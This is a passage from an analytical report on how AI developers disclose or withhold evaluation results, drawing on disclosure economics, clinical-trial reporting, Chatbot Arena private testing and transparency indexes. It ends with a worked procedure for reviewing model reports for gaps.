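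Outsiders still need to know whether the safeguards exist, because otherwise they can't tell if the classification led to any precautions. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its High security controls in place for ChatGPT agent.

### Reporting the finding and the classification separately

A model report should use separate sentences to state what the evidence shows and how the developer is treating the model. How a developer treats a model doesn't follow from the evidence, as Anthropic showed when it decided to add safeguards below the CB-2 threshold.

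| Finding | Treatment | Possible wording | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled in | Safeguards for the threshold | "Our tests show that the model has reached Critical." | GPT-6 Astra, cyber, September 2026 |
| Not ruled out | Safeguards for the threshold | "We have not shown that the model is High. We are treating it as High as a precaution." | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber |
| Judged below, with low confidence | Some extra safeguards | "We think the model is below the threshold but near it. We have added safeguards anyway." | Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons |
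| Ruled out | No extra safeguards | "Our tests rule out High." | GPT-5.3-Codex, self-improvement |

The developer should print the evidence against its classification next to the evidence for it, as OpenAI did with the CyScenarioBench result. It should list the safeguards in place, including security controls, and give its estimate of p or explain why it can't. Executives should use the report's wording in their posts, because far more people will read the posts than the report.

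A precautionary classification also needs a review date and a description of the evidence that would confirm the risk or rule it out. OpenAI resolved Astra's status in less than four weeks. OpenAI's biology classification began in July 2025 without definitive evidence, and seven months later the company was still writing that it was "treating" new models as High. Readers of the later report would want to know whether OpenAI had found the missing evidence or stopped looking for it.

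## How reporting rules affect what gets tested and published

A developer that can't rule out a danger has to decide whether to run another test, and then whether to publish the result. Both decisions depend partly on how readers interpret a missing result. If readers assume the worst, the developer benefits from publishing almost any result, but if they assume that nothing has changed, it benefits from withholding bad ones. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for companies that sell products or shares, and some of their conclusions are inconvenient for people who write reporting rules.

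### Why silence should give a bad result away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove the quality of its product will end up disclosing it, even if the quality is poor. Suppose every developer has run the same test, and the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. If everyone stays silent, readers assume each developer scored the average, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then gains by publishing, so readers conclude that those who are still silent average 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing too, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a result of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

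Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that readers give silence too much credit unless they value it as the lowest possible result. Suppose they assign it a higher value, T. Only developers with results below T would stay silent, so the average result among silent developers would also be below T.

The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which hold poorly for AI evaluations. Readers must be able to trust that published results are true, and publishing must cost nothing. In models by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), which Smith describes, a developer publishes only if the gain exceeds a cost, c. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off for publishing, T, satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, developers with results below 0.2 don't publish, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody does. For an AI developer, the cost might be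 engineers' time or the risk of exposing trade secrets.

Readers also have to respond to small differences between results. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies what happens when readers choose among only a few actions. For example, a customer might buy a model only if its expected quality is at least 0.6. Every developer with a result of 0.2 or more can truthfully announce that its result is "at least 0.2". If they all do, the average among them is 0.6 and the customer buys. A developer with a result of 0.3 therefore makes a sale it would have lost by reporting its exact score. Capability thresholds encourage equally vague statements, because a regulator may ask only whether a model is above or below the threshold.

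Finally, everyone has to agree on which results are good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses companies that don't know what their audience prefers. A high score on a hacking test could both attract a security company and alarm a regulator, so a developer unsure which reader matters more might publish nothing.

### How untested models provide cover for bad results

Unravelling also requires readers to know that a developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to disclose information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's earnings. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed.

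The cut-off is easy to calculate for results spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of developers with no evidence. The silent group contains those developers, whose models average 0.5, and the developers with results below the cut-off T, whose models average T/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off gets the same credit from publishing as from staying silent, so T must equal the average of the silent group:

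T = [0.5p + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

The solution is T = √p/(1 + √p).

| Developers with evidence | Those below this result stay silent | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When the share of developers with evidence rises from 50% to 90%, readers become much more suspicious of silence. The share of developers hiding a result hardly changes, though, because more of them have a result to hide, which offsets the effect of the greater suspicion. More testing still helps readers, because the share of developers that publish rises from 29% to 68%.

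For a danger score, where a low result is favourable, the cut-offs are reversed. Developers stay silent about results above 0.59 if half of them have evidence, and above 0.76 if 90% do.

Developers with no evidence lose from this. Their models average 0.5, but readers credit them with 0.41 or 0.24 because readers can't distinguish these developers from those with bad results. These developers would benefit if they could prove that they hadn't run the test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same weakness in several disclosure models, where unravelling fails when others don't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none.

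### When silence leaves an old score on display

So far, a developer that reports nothing has had a blank next to its name. If the developer carries an earlier assessment forward, readers see a number instead.

Suppose a developer's old score is 0.5, a new version's result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer publishes the new result only if it is better. Half the time, it publishes a result that averages 0.75. Otherwise, the old 0.5 stays in place. The expected displayed score is therefore 0.625, although new results average 0.5. If the developer then gets a second, independent result and publishes it only if it beats the displayed score, the expected score rises to 0.708.

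| New versions since the old score | Expected displayed score if high is favourable | Expected displayed score if low is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

The true average is 0.5 throughout. On a danger test, the same habit makes the average model look safer with every version, even though nobody has published a false number.

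In practice, a model's versions are not independent, and they tend to become more capable. This reduces the problem on ordinary capability tests, because most new results are improvements that the developer wants to publish, but makes it worse on danger tests. If a model's danger score starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 with each version, the developer never gets a new result it wants to publish. After three more versions, the true score is 0.8 but the displayed score is still 0.5.

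A sceptical reader who knew that the developer had tested the new version would infer that it scored below the old 0.5, because the developer keeps showing the old score only when the new one is worse. Those worse results average 0.25. If readers therefore assumed a score of 0.25, a developer with a new result of 0.4 would gain by publishing it, and unravelling would start again. Carrying a score forward is harmful because readers who would question a blank may accept the old number as current.

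### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish every result can discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a seller that can test its product. The seller tests and discloses the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose again that results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a test costs 0.05. If publication is voluntary and readers believe that nobody has tested, a developer that publishes nothing gets 0.5 in credit. It can do better by testing in secret and publishing only a result above 0.5. Its expected credit is then 0.625, or 0.575 after subtracting the cost of the test. Readers can work this out too, so they will stop believing that nobody has tested. Once they assume that every developer has a result, a developer that publishes nothing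 gets almost no credit, so each developer has to test and publish.

If a law instead requires developers to publish every result they have, a developer that tests expects 0.5, or 0.45 after the cost of testing. A developer that doesn't test gets 0.5, because its silence is now good evidence that it has no result. So no developer tests, and the public learns less than it would without the law.

This depends on developers obeying the law and on readers accepting an average guess. A developer may also need the result for its own decisions, such as which safeguards to build. But the incentive is still a concern for optional tests. If a safety team proposes an extra experiment on weapons-related skills, the company's lawyers may say that the company would have to publish whatever the team found.

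Matthews and Postlewaite also found cases in which customers would prefer that nobody had the information when they buy. That conclusion concerns buyers' own purchases, so it is much harder to apply to a model whose misuse could hurt people who never bought it.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or stay silent. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher one. In theory, the first player should show every number except 1, and the second should treat silence as a 1.

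Players showed high numbers and hid low ones, but they hid more than the theory predicts. Many of the players guessing the number were not suspicious enough when it was withheld, at least until they received repeated feedback. The players who withheld numbers expected this and were right on average, so withholding benefited them. A laboratory game with a single number is much simpler than a model report, but it also removes most of the excuses for misreading silence, because the first player could disclose the number without penalty and everyone knew that player had seen it.

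In a field study of 1,303 widely released films, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that films earned roughly 10–30% more at the American box office if studios had not shown them to critics beforehand. Some viewers apparently failed to infer that the studios expected bad reviews. The studios chose which films to withhold from critics, so other differences between the films could explain part of the higher earnings.

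Evidence about AI is more indirect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Almost all had a model card, but only 376 cards had fields specifically about safety. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the documentation covered, which suggests that users don't avoid models whose developers say little about safety. However, the study counted safety-related keywords, which shows how much a developer wrote, not whether it published test results. It also covered only models that were already popular, so it would have missed any that users had rejected because of poor documentation.

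Repeated feedback helped players in the experiment, but buyers of AI models seldom learn what an unpublished test would have shown. A VoxEU article on disclosure research concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

### Antidepressant trials that disappeared

Measuring selective publication requires a complete list of studies, including unpublished ones. Erick Turner and colleagues had such a list for a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, because drug companies had to submit their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved. They compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal publications.

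The FDA judged 38 of the trials to be positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as unsuccessful. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA judged 51% to be. The drugs' average effect also looked about 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

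Each drug still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, even with the missing trials included. The researchers could not establish whether companies, authors or journal editors were responsible for the omissions. But the literature as a whole could mislead even if every paper in it was accurate, and a reader could not have discovered the missing trials from the journals alone.

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. The EU's AI Office receives reports on the most capable models under the Code of Practice, so it might eventually make a similar comparison, but only if developers include results they would prefer not to report.

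### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would beat it about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 11 points would win about 52% of the time.

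In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million contests and 243 models from 42 providers. Some providers had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. The researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and traced 27 private models in them to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks raised Meta's total to 43. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

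Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

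The intervals around the identical copies' scores imply a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent, publishing the better of two identical copies would raise the score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They did not have the scores of Meta's private models, so their study can't show how much Meta gained, if anything.

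LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, an amount they had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new people voted. It also said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use them, and that it had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers worked, test nine unreleased models that year.

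LMArena is right that the inflation fades as new votes come in, because luck does not carry over to votes cast after the provider has made its choice. Its reply about the identical copies is weaker. It argued that their confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a provider exploits this noise when it publishes only the highest score.

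New votes also don't remove the gain from choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this choice useful because it helps providers find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that the chosen version may suit the leaderboard without being better in general. Private tests also give providers data they can use to fit models to the leaderboard. When the researchers submitted three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain doesn't establish what would happen with human voters.

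Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs large developers to take part.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, address the role of luck in scores but not the secrecy of testing. Arena marks a score from before a model's release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A provider cannot stop the test of a public model once it begins, but it can withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena sends the results of anonymous tests only to the provider. The rules don't require Arena to publish how many versions a provider tried, which readers would need to know to judge how much luck might have contributed to a preliminary score.

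### Old scores for rival models

A developer can also make its new model look better by comparing it with a rival's old score. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it highlighted a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had published the GPT-4 score nine months earlier and had shown the model five worked examples, while Google used 32 samples of Gemini's reasoning for each question.

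Google's technical report included fairer comparisons. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both models used the 32-sample method, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both used five examples. Microsoft researchers soon raised GPT-4's score to 90.1% with more elaborate prompting. Readers of the headline comparison could have mistaken a difference in elicitation for a difference between the models.

A developer has little reason to spend money on improving a competitor's score, so the score it reports may be too low. The competitor has a reason to correct that error, which makes correction more likely than when a developer fails to report its own bad result, but it may come after buyers have chosen. The developer can avoid the problem by running both models with the same budget and harness.

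### Preregistration and registers of runs

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published after that, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Registration probably explains some of the drop, though better standard care could also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit. Preregistration alone doesn't prevent selective publication, however, because a developer could register a test and never report it.

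Preregistration would be easier to cheat in AI evaluations than in drug trials. A drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of people, whereas a developer may be able to run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. An outside organisation can prevent this by holding the test questions and recording when the developer first receives them. The main drawbacks are delay and inflexibility, because evaluators often discover only during a test that the harness needs changing.

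A register of all runs deals with Dye's problem more directly. If it is complete, readers can see who has a result and who doesn't, so developers with bad results can no longer pass as untested, and a developer that never ran the test can prove it. Arena could easily create such a register because every private test already takes place on its platform. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased models, and to limit providers to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Publishing all the scores could lead developers to do their early testing elsewhere. Arena could reduce that risk by publishing only the number of versions and the range of their scores.

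Tests on a developer's own computers are harder to register. A company may run the same benchmark on hundreds of intermediate versions during training, and listing every run would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule might require the company to register every run on a version it considered releasing, along with the date and whether the run finished. Somebody also has to check for omissions, for instance by comparing the register with computing logs.

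Even a legal duty to report may not be enough without enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 clinical trials that had to report results under US law. Only 41% reported by the one-year deadline, and 64% reported at all.

### Expiry dates and compulsory tests

An expiry date stops a developer from using an old score to hide a worse new result. If the displayed 0.5 disappears when a new version comes out, readers see a blank and have to ask why. This is an improvement, but it only restores the situation in Dye's model, where the developer can still hide a bad result if readers think it may not have tested the new version.

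The date of a score also has to be public. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold accurate observations of a changing quantity, when others can't tell how old each observation is. If proving the age takes any money or effort, people with fresh information prove it and those with sufficiently stale information stay silent. A reader should therefore suspect that an undated score is old. The model assumes that the quantity tends to return to an average, which fits a fluctuating market better than AI capabilities that mostly rise, so its exact age cut-offs for staying silent may not apply to AI scores.

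The main cost is that a small developer might have to pay for a new test when the old one is still sound.

Compulsory testing is the natural answer to Matthews and Postlewaite's paradox, because developers who must run a test as well as publish the result cannot avoid disclosure by remaining ignorant. The rule must specify which version to test, with which safeguards on or off, and how much effort to put into elicitation. Otherwise a developer can comply by running the least demanding test available and reporting weak capabilities. Even a good rule will become less useful as its tests become saturated.

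Letting developers choose the test creates a different problem. *Test Design*, an economic analysis of sellers who decide which test to take and whether to disclose the result, finds that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate, and that a regulator could improve the information and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for a certificate. For example, if model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, models that pass a test with a pass mark of 0.2 have an average quality of 0.6, while a pass mark of 0.5 raises that average to 0.75. A higher standard also discourages weak candidates from paying for a test they will probably fail. For dangerous capabilities, regulators would usually want the score as well, since a model just below the limit needs closer attention than one far below it.

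### Independent publication

An outside evaluator that publishes regardless of the result takes the decision to publish away from the developer. This is still rare. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations in its data had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. A second source would therefore often report a different result, though the difference could come from the evaluation settings as easily as from selective reporting. Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to tell which. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce it, and developers filled in none.

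Independent evaluation is expensive, and developers can still influence which results get published. A developer may give outside evaluators access only to models it expects to do well, so the selection happens before testing starts. An evaluator that depends on developers for access or income may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Evaluators also select from their own results. METR, for example, publishes only the time horizons it trusts.

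Ideally, someone other than the developer chooses which models to test, and the contract guarantees publication, or at least a notice that a result exists. This is easiest for models that anyone can use. For unreleased models, or versions without safeguards, the developer has to cooperate or a regulator has to compel it to.

### Scoring silence as failure

An index can count missing information against a developer, so that readers don't have to notice the gap themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering areas such as data, computing power and risk evaluations. A developer gets a point for an indicator only if it discloses the information.

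The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is good evidence that developers respond to the prospect of a low score, although those willing to take part may have been more open than the rest. The average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, but the researchers had changed the indicators, so developers did not necessarily become that much more secretive.

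The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its expert reviewers give companies letter grades based on public documents and answers to a questionnaire. A company that provides no evidence can get a poor grade, but no fixed rule scores every gap as zero. Reviewers can therefore consider good reasons for withholding information, but this makes grades harder for outsiders to predict or check.

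Giving a model a zero when its developer reports nothing encourages disclosure, but zero is a poor estimate of the model's performance. In the earlier example, if readers assumed a score of 0 for every developer that reported nothing, any developer with a result above 0 would gain by publishing it. Only developers with no evidence would still report nothing. Their models would average 0.5, so zero would be too low for nearly all of them. An index should therefore present the zero as a score for disclosure, not as a measurement of the model.

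The rule also rewards developers for publishing something, whether or not it is informative. A company could earn a point with a weak test that it knew its model would pass, while another lost a point for keeping a sound but hazardous result private. Requiring the evidence to meet a minimum standard would make it harder to earn points with weak tests. The company that withheld its result could earn the point through a statement from an independent body that has seen it.

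On a danger test, where lower scores are better, recording a missing result as 0 would give a developer that reported nothing the best possible score. An index designed to penalise missing results has to assign the highest danger score instead. A safety table meant to inform a decision should leave the score blank and state whether the developer ran the test and withheld the result, never ran it, or didn't answer when asked.

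## Checking what a published report leaves out

An index can count the gaps in many companies' reports, but people reading a single report have to find the gaps themselves. Researchers who compared published reports with checklists found that some kinds of information are missing much more often than others.

### Gaps in three detailed reports

The most thorough comparison is Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They graded spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose some of the most detailed reports at the time, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so none of them could have been trying to meet it.

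For each benchmark in a report, two of the researchers separately judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. Only one did this for Gemini. All three then settled the disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The three researchers had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably grade the same reports differently.

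OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its questions about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. A report combining the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them in full. (STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other.) No developer met the other seven. They gave no sample questions, no full account of their elicitation, and no concrete description of the results that would have changed their conclusions.

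All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Only Google DeepMind's gave confidence intervals, and it was the only one without human scores. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to its six chemistry and biology results, the model was ahead on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had caught up with experts. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test favors the model.

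In the o3 report, OpenAI found no improvement over the previous model, o1, on the virology questions. Both models scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, which requires models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it could measure. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole difference. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when the o3 report came out. OpenAI named the format it used, but readers of the report had no warning that the format might matter.

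Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they did not grade any later ones. One sign of progress is that in February 2026 OpenAI described the canary thresholds that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, which gave readers more information about what would have changed the classification. Those thresholds were for cybersecurity, so the example doesn't show whether reporting on biology improved. Reports were also still hard to compare in September 2026, when several companies released models in the same week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) noted in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI companies often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

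### More about capabilities than about risks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies in less detail. It scores 13 companies on their May 2025 flagship models, including the same three models or model families.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability results at release | 12 |
| Risk results at release | 4 |
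| Names of the outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the first two rows differ for commercial reasons, because good capability results help a company sell its model and a published risk could later help somebody sue the company. As the last row shows, no company disclosed how many test questions were in its training data, so readers couldn't tell how much contamination had raised any of the capability scores in the first row.

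The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. The counts therefore describe models that developers have since replaced, and some of the companies may now disclose more.

Companies also became less willing to help. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% for 2025. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The last explanation is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

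### What a blank means

*Evaluation Cards* collects results from leaderboards, developers and independent evaluators in one database, and measures how well each benchmark is documented. Its completeness score uses 28 fields, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations, and gives partial credit for partly completed fields. The median across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%. Every benchmark had a score and a score type, and none had a link to a preregistration.

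A separate check asks whether somebody else could repeat a result. For an ordinary test it requires only two settings, the maximum number of tokens the model could produce and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Agentic tests also need a few others, such as the evaluation plan and limits. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agentic result included the plan or the limits. (Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so a missing value there isn't necessarily an omission.)

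The 10.7% figure probably makes documentation look worse than it is. The database takes much of its benchmark information from automatically generated summaries, and it had matching summaries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other 424, the missing details may be in papers that nobody has imported.

According to *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval Coalition's guide to the database, a blank means "not reported" and is never an estimate. A reader should not replace it with a zero, an average or the previous model's score. The guide also suggests treating an undisclosed detail as a claim that somebody chose not to make. This goes too far, because the detail may be public but missing from the database. The guide's suggested wording is more careful, since it limits the statement to the evaluations "in the corpus" and gives the date of the snapshot.

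The transparency index shows how easily people can miss a disclosure. For six companies that had not submitted reports, Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves and also had an AI agent search for it. On average, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed material they had found for 8. After the researchers sent draft scores to all 13 companies, the companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some of these changes reflected new information, but a reviewer who publishes without asking the developer will probably list some gaps that don't exist.

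### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already tested the model's safety. Google published a short card three weeks after the release. Reed and colleagues graded a later report, dated June 27. The transparency index gives credit only for risk results published when the model is released, which may be why Google isn't among the four companies in the table.

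Users can reasonably expect faults in a model that Google calls experimental, but the label is a poor reason to delay risk results, because people could already use the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it wouldn't publish a separate system card because the model wasn't a frontier model. A month later, it launched a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1's scores on harmful content, jailbreaks and other subjects. OpenAI's explanation was consistent with the voluntary commitments that it and other companies made at the White House in 2023, which called for reports only on significant new models more powerful than those already available. But the developer decides whether a model qualifies. California's SB 53 now defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, which is more objective, but outsiders can seldom check the figure. Of the companies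 in the transparency index, only IBM and Writer disclosed it.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a model card dated August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That was a useful disclosure because it ruled out one explanation for the missing results, that nobody had run the tests. Without the results, though, readers still couldn't tell what the tests had found.

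Delays like these are also common outside the American companies, as SemiAnalysis found when it checked Chinese releases. A reviewer should record the model's release date and the report's publication date separately, because a complete report published six weeks after release is too late for anyone who had to decide on the first day whether to use the model.

### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer needs the new report, the developer's previous one, its current safety framework, and anything outside evaluators have published about the model. A dated copy of each is useful because developers sometimes revise their reports.

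For each result, a reader can note which version of the model the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how much effort it could put into an answer, and compare these details with the product that people can use. A difference doesn't make a result useless, but the developer should explain it. The version of the test matters too. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The score was for one part of MATH-500, a smaller version of that benchmark.

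The next step is to put a test date beside every result. The report's date isn't enough, because a report from September can contain a test from January. If a result has no test date, the reader can mark it "undated" and check the verbs used to describe it. "Remains below the threshold" and "continues to show low risk" often mean that the developer has carried an old conclusion forward. If a report cites an earlier one, the reader can follow the citations back to the original test.

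The best way to find a silent omission is to compare the report with the previous one. A reviewer can list every test in the earlier report and mark each one as repeated, replaced, dropped with an explanation, or missing. Developers have good reasons to drop tests, such as saturation or a faulty answer key, but they should state the reason somewhere. If a developer replaced a test, the reviewer should check whether the new one is easier. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents AI models as trading cards, lets readers compare what companies disclosed and look for gaps. Comparing a report with the previous one can't reveal a test that the developer has never mentioned, so the reviewer should also look for tests the developer promised in its own framework and tests its competitors report.

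Readers can find excluded runs by comparing the number of runs that the developer planned, started and scored. Words such as "valid" and "completed" suggest that there were other runs. Readers can also compare the number of tasks scored with the benchmark's published size. For example, OpenAI's 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench came from 34 of the 40 challenges. The score for the full set would be 76.5% if the missing six were all failures and 91.5% if they were all successes. If the developer gives only a percentage, readers can ask for the numerator and denominator.

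The reviewer should then separate the developer's findings from its decisions. One way is to cross out every sentence about safeguards and classifications, then check whether the rest supports a conclusion about what the model can do.

A reviewer should find out who could have stopped an unfavourable result from being published. For the developer's own tests, the developer could have. For an outside evaluation, the reviewer should look for the evaluator's own account, which may include findings or limits that the developer's summary omits. The reviewer also needs to know who paid for the work, what access the evaluator had, and whether the contract let the developer approve or block the text. If an evaluator could not publish an objection, the lack of one is not evidence that it agreed. When neither side discloses the terms, the reviewer should write that the publication rights are unknown.

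### The procedure applied to an invented report

Suppose a developer publishes this summary:

> We tested Model 5 before its release on September 14. In 20 valid runs on our network-attack range, it never took control of the network. Model 5 therefore does not pose a serious cyber risk. Its biological capabilities remain below our High threshold. An outside evaluator reviewed our methods and raised no objections. We have applied our standard safeguards.

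The report on Model 4, published on January 20, gave results for the same attack range, a set of biology questions and a test of AI research skills. The new report leaves out the test of AI research skills. Its sentence about biology gives no date, score or model version, and the word "remain" suggests that the sentence is based on Model 4's results. The conclusion about cyber risk depends entirely on a null result, and the word "valid" suggests that the developer excluded some runs.

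Before the developer answers any questions, the reviewer can already describe the three main problems accurately:

| Problem | What the reviewer can write |
|---|---|
| Silent omission | "The January report included a test of AI research skills. The September report does not mention it, and we do not know whether the developer ran it." |
| Undated result | "The developer gives no test date, score or model version for its conclusion about biology. The conclusion may describe Model 4." |
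| Null result read as safety | "Twenty failures leave a success rate of up to 13.9% possible on this range, at 95% confidence. We do not know how many runs the developer excluded." |

The report doesn't contain enough evidence to claim either that the developer hid a bad result on AI research or that Model 5 was dangerous in biology.

Suppose the developer replies that it started 25 runs on the attack range and excluded five in which the model reached its target through a fault in the network. It says that it ran no biology test on Model 5, and that it skipped the AI research test because it was replacing that test's tasks. It adds that the outside evaluator read a description of the cyber test but never used the model, and that the developer had the right to block the evaluator's statement.

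Because the developer wants to rule out a capability, the five excluded runs count as successes, which raises the 95% upper bound on the success rate from 13.9% to about 38%.

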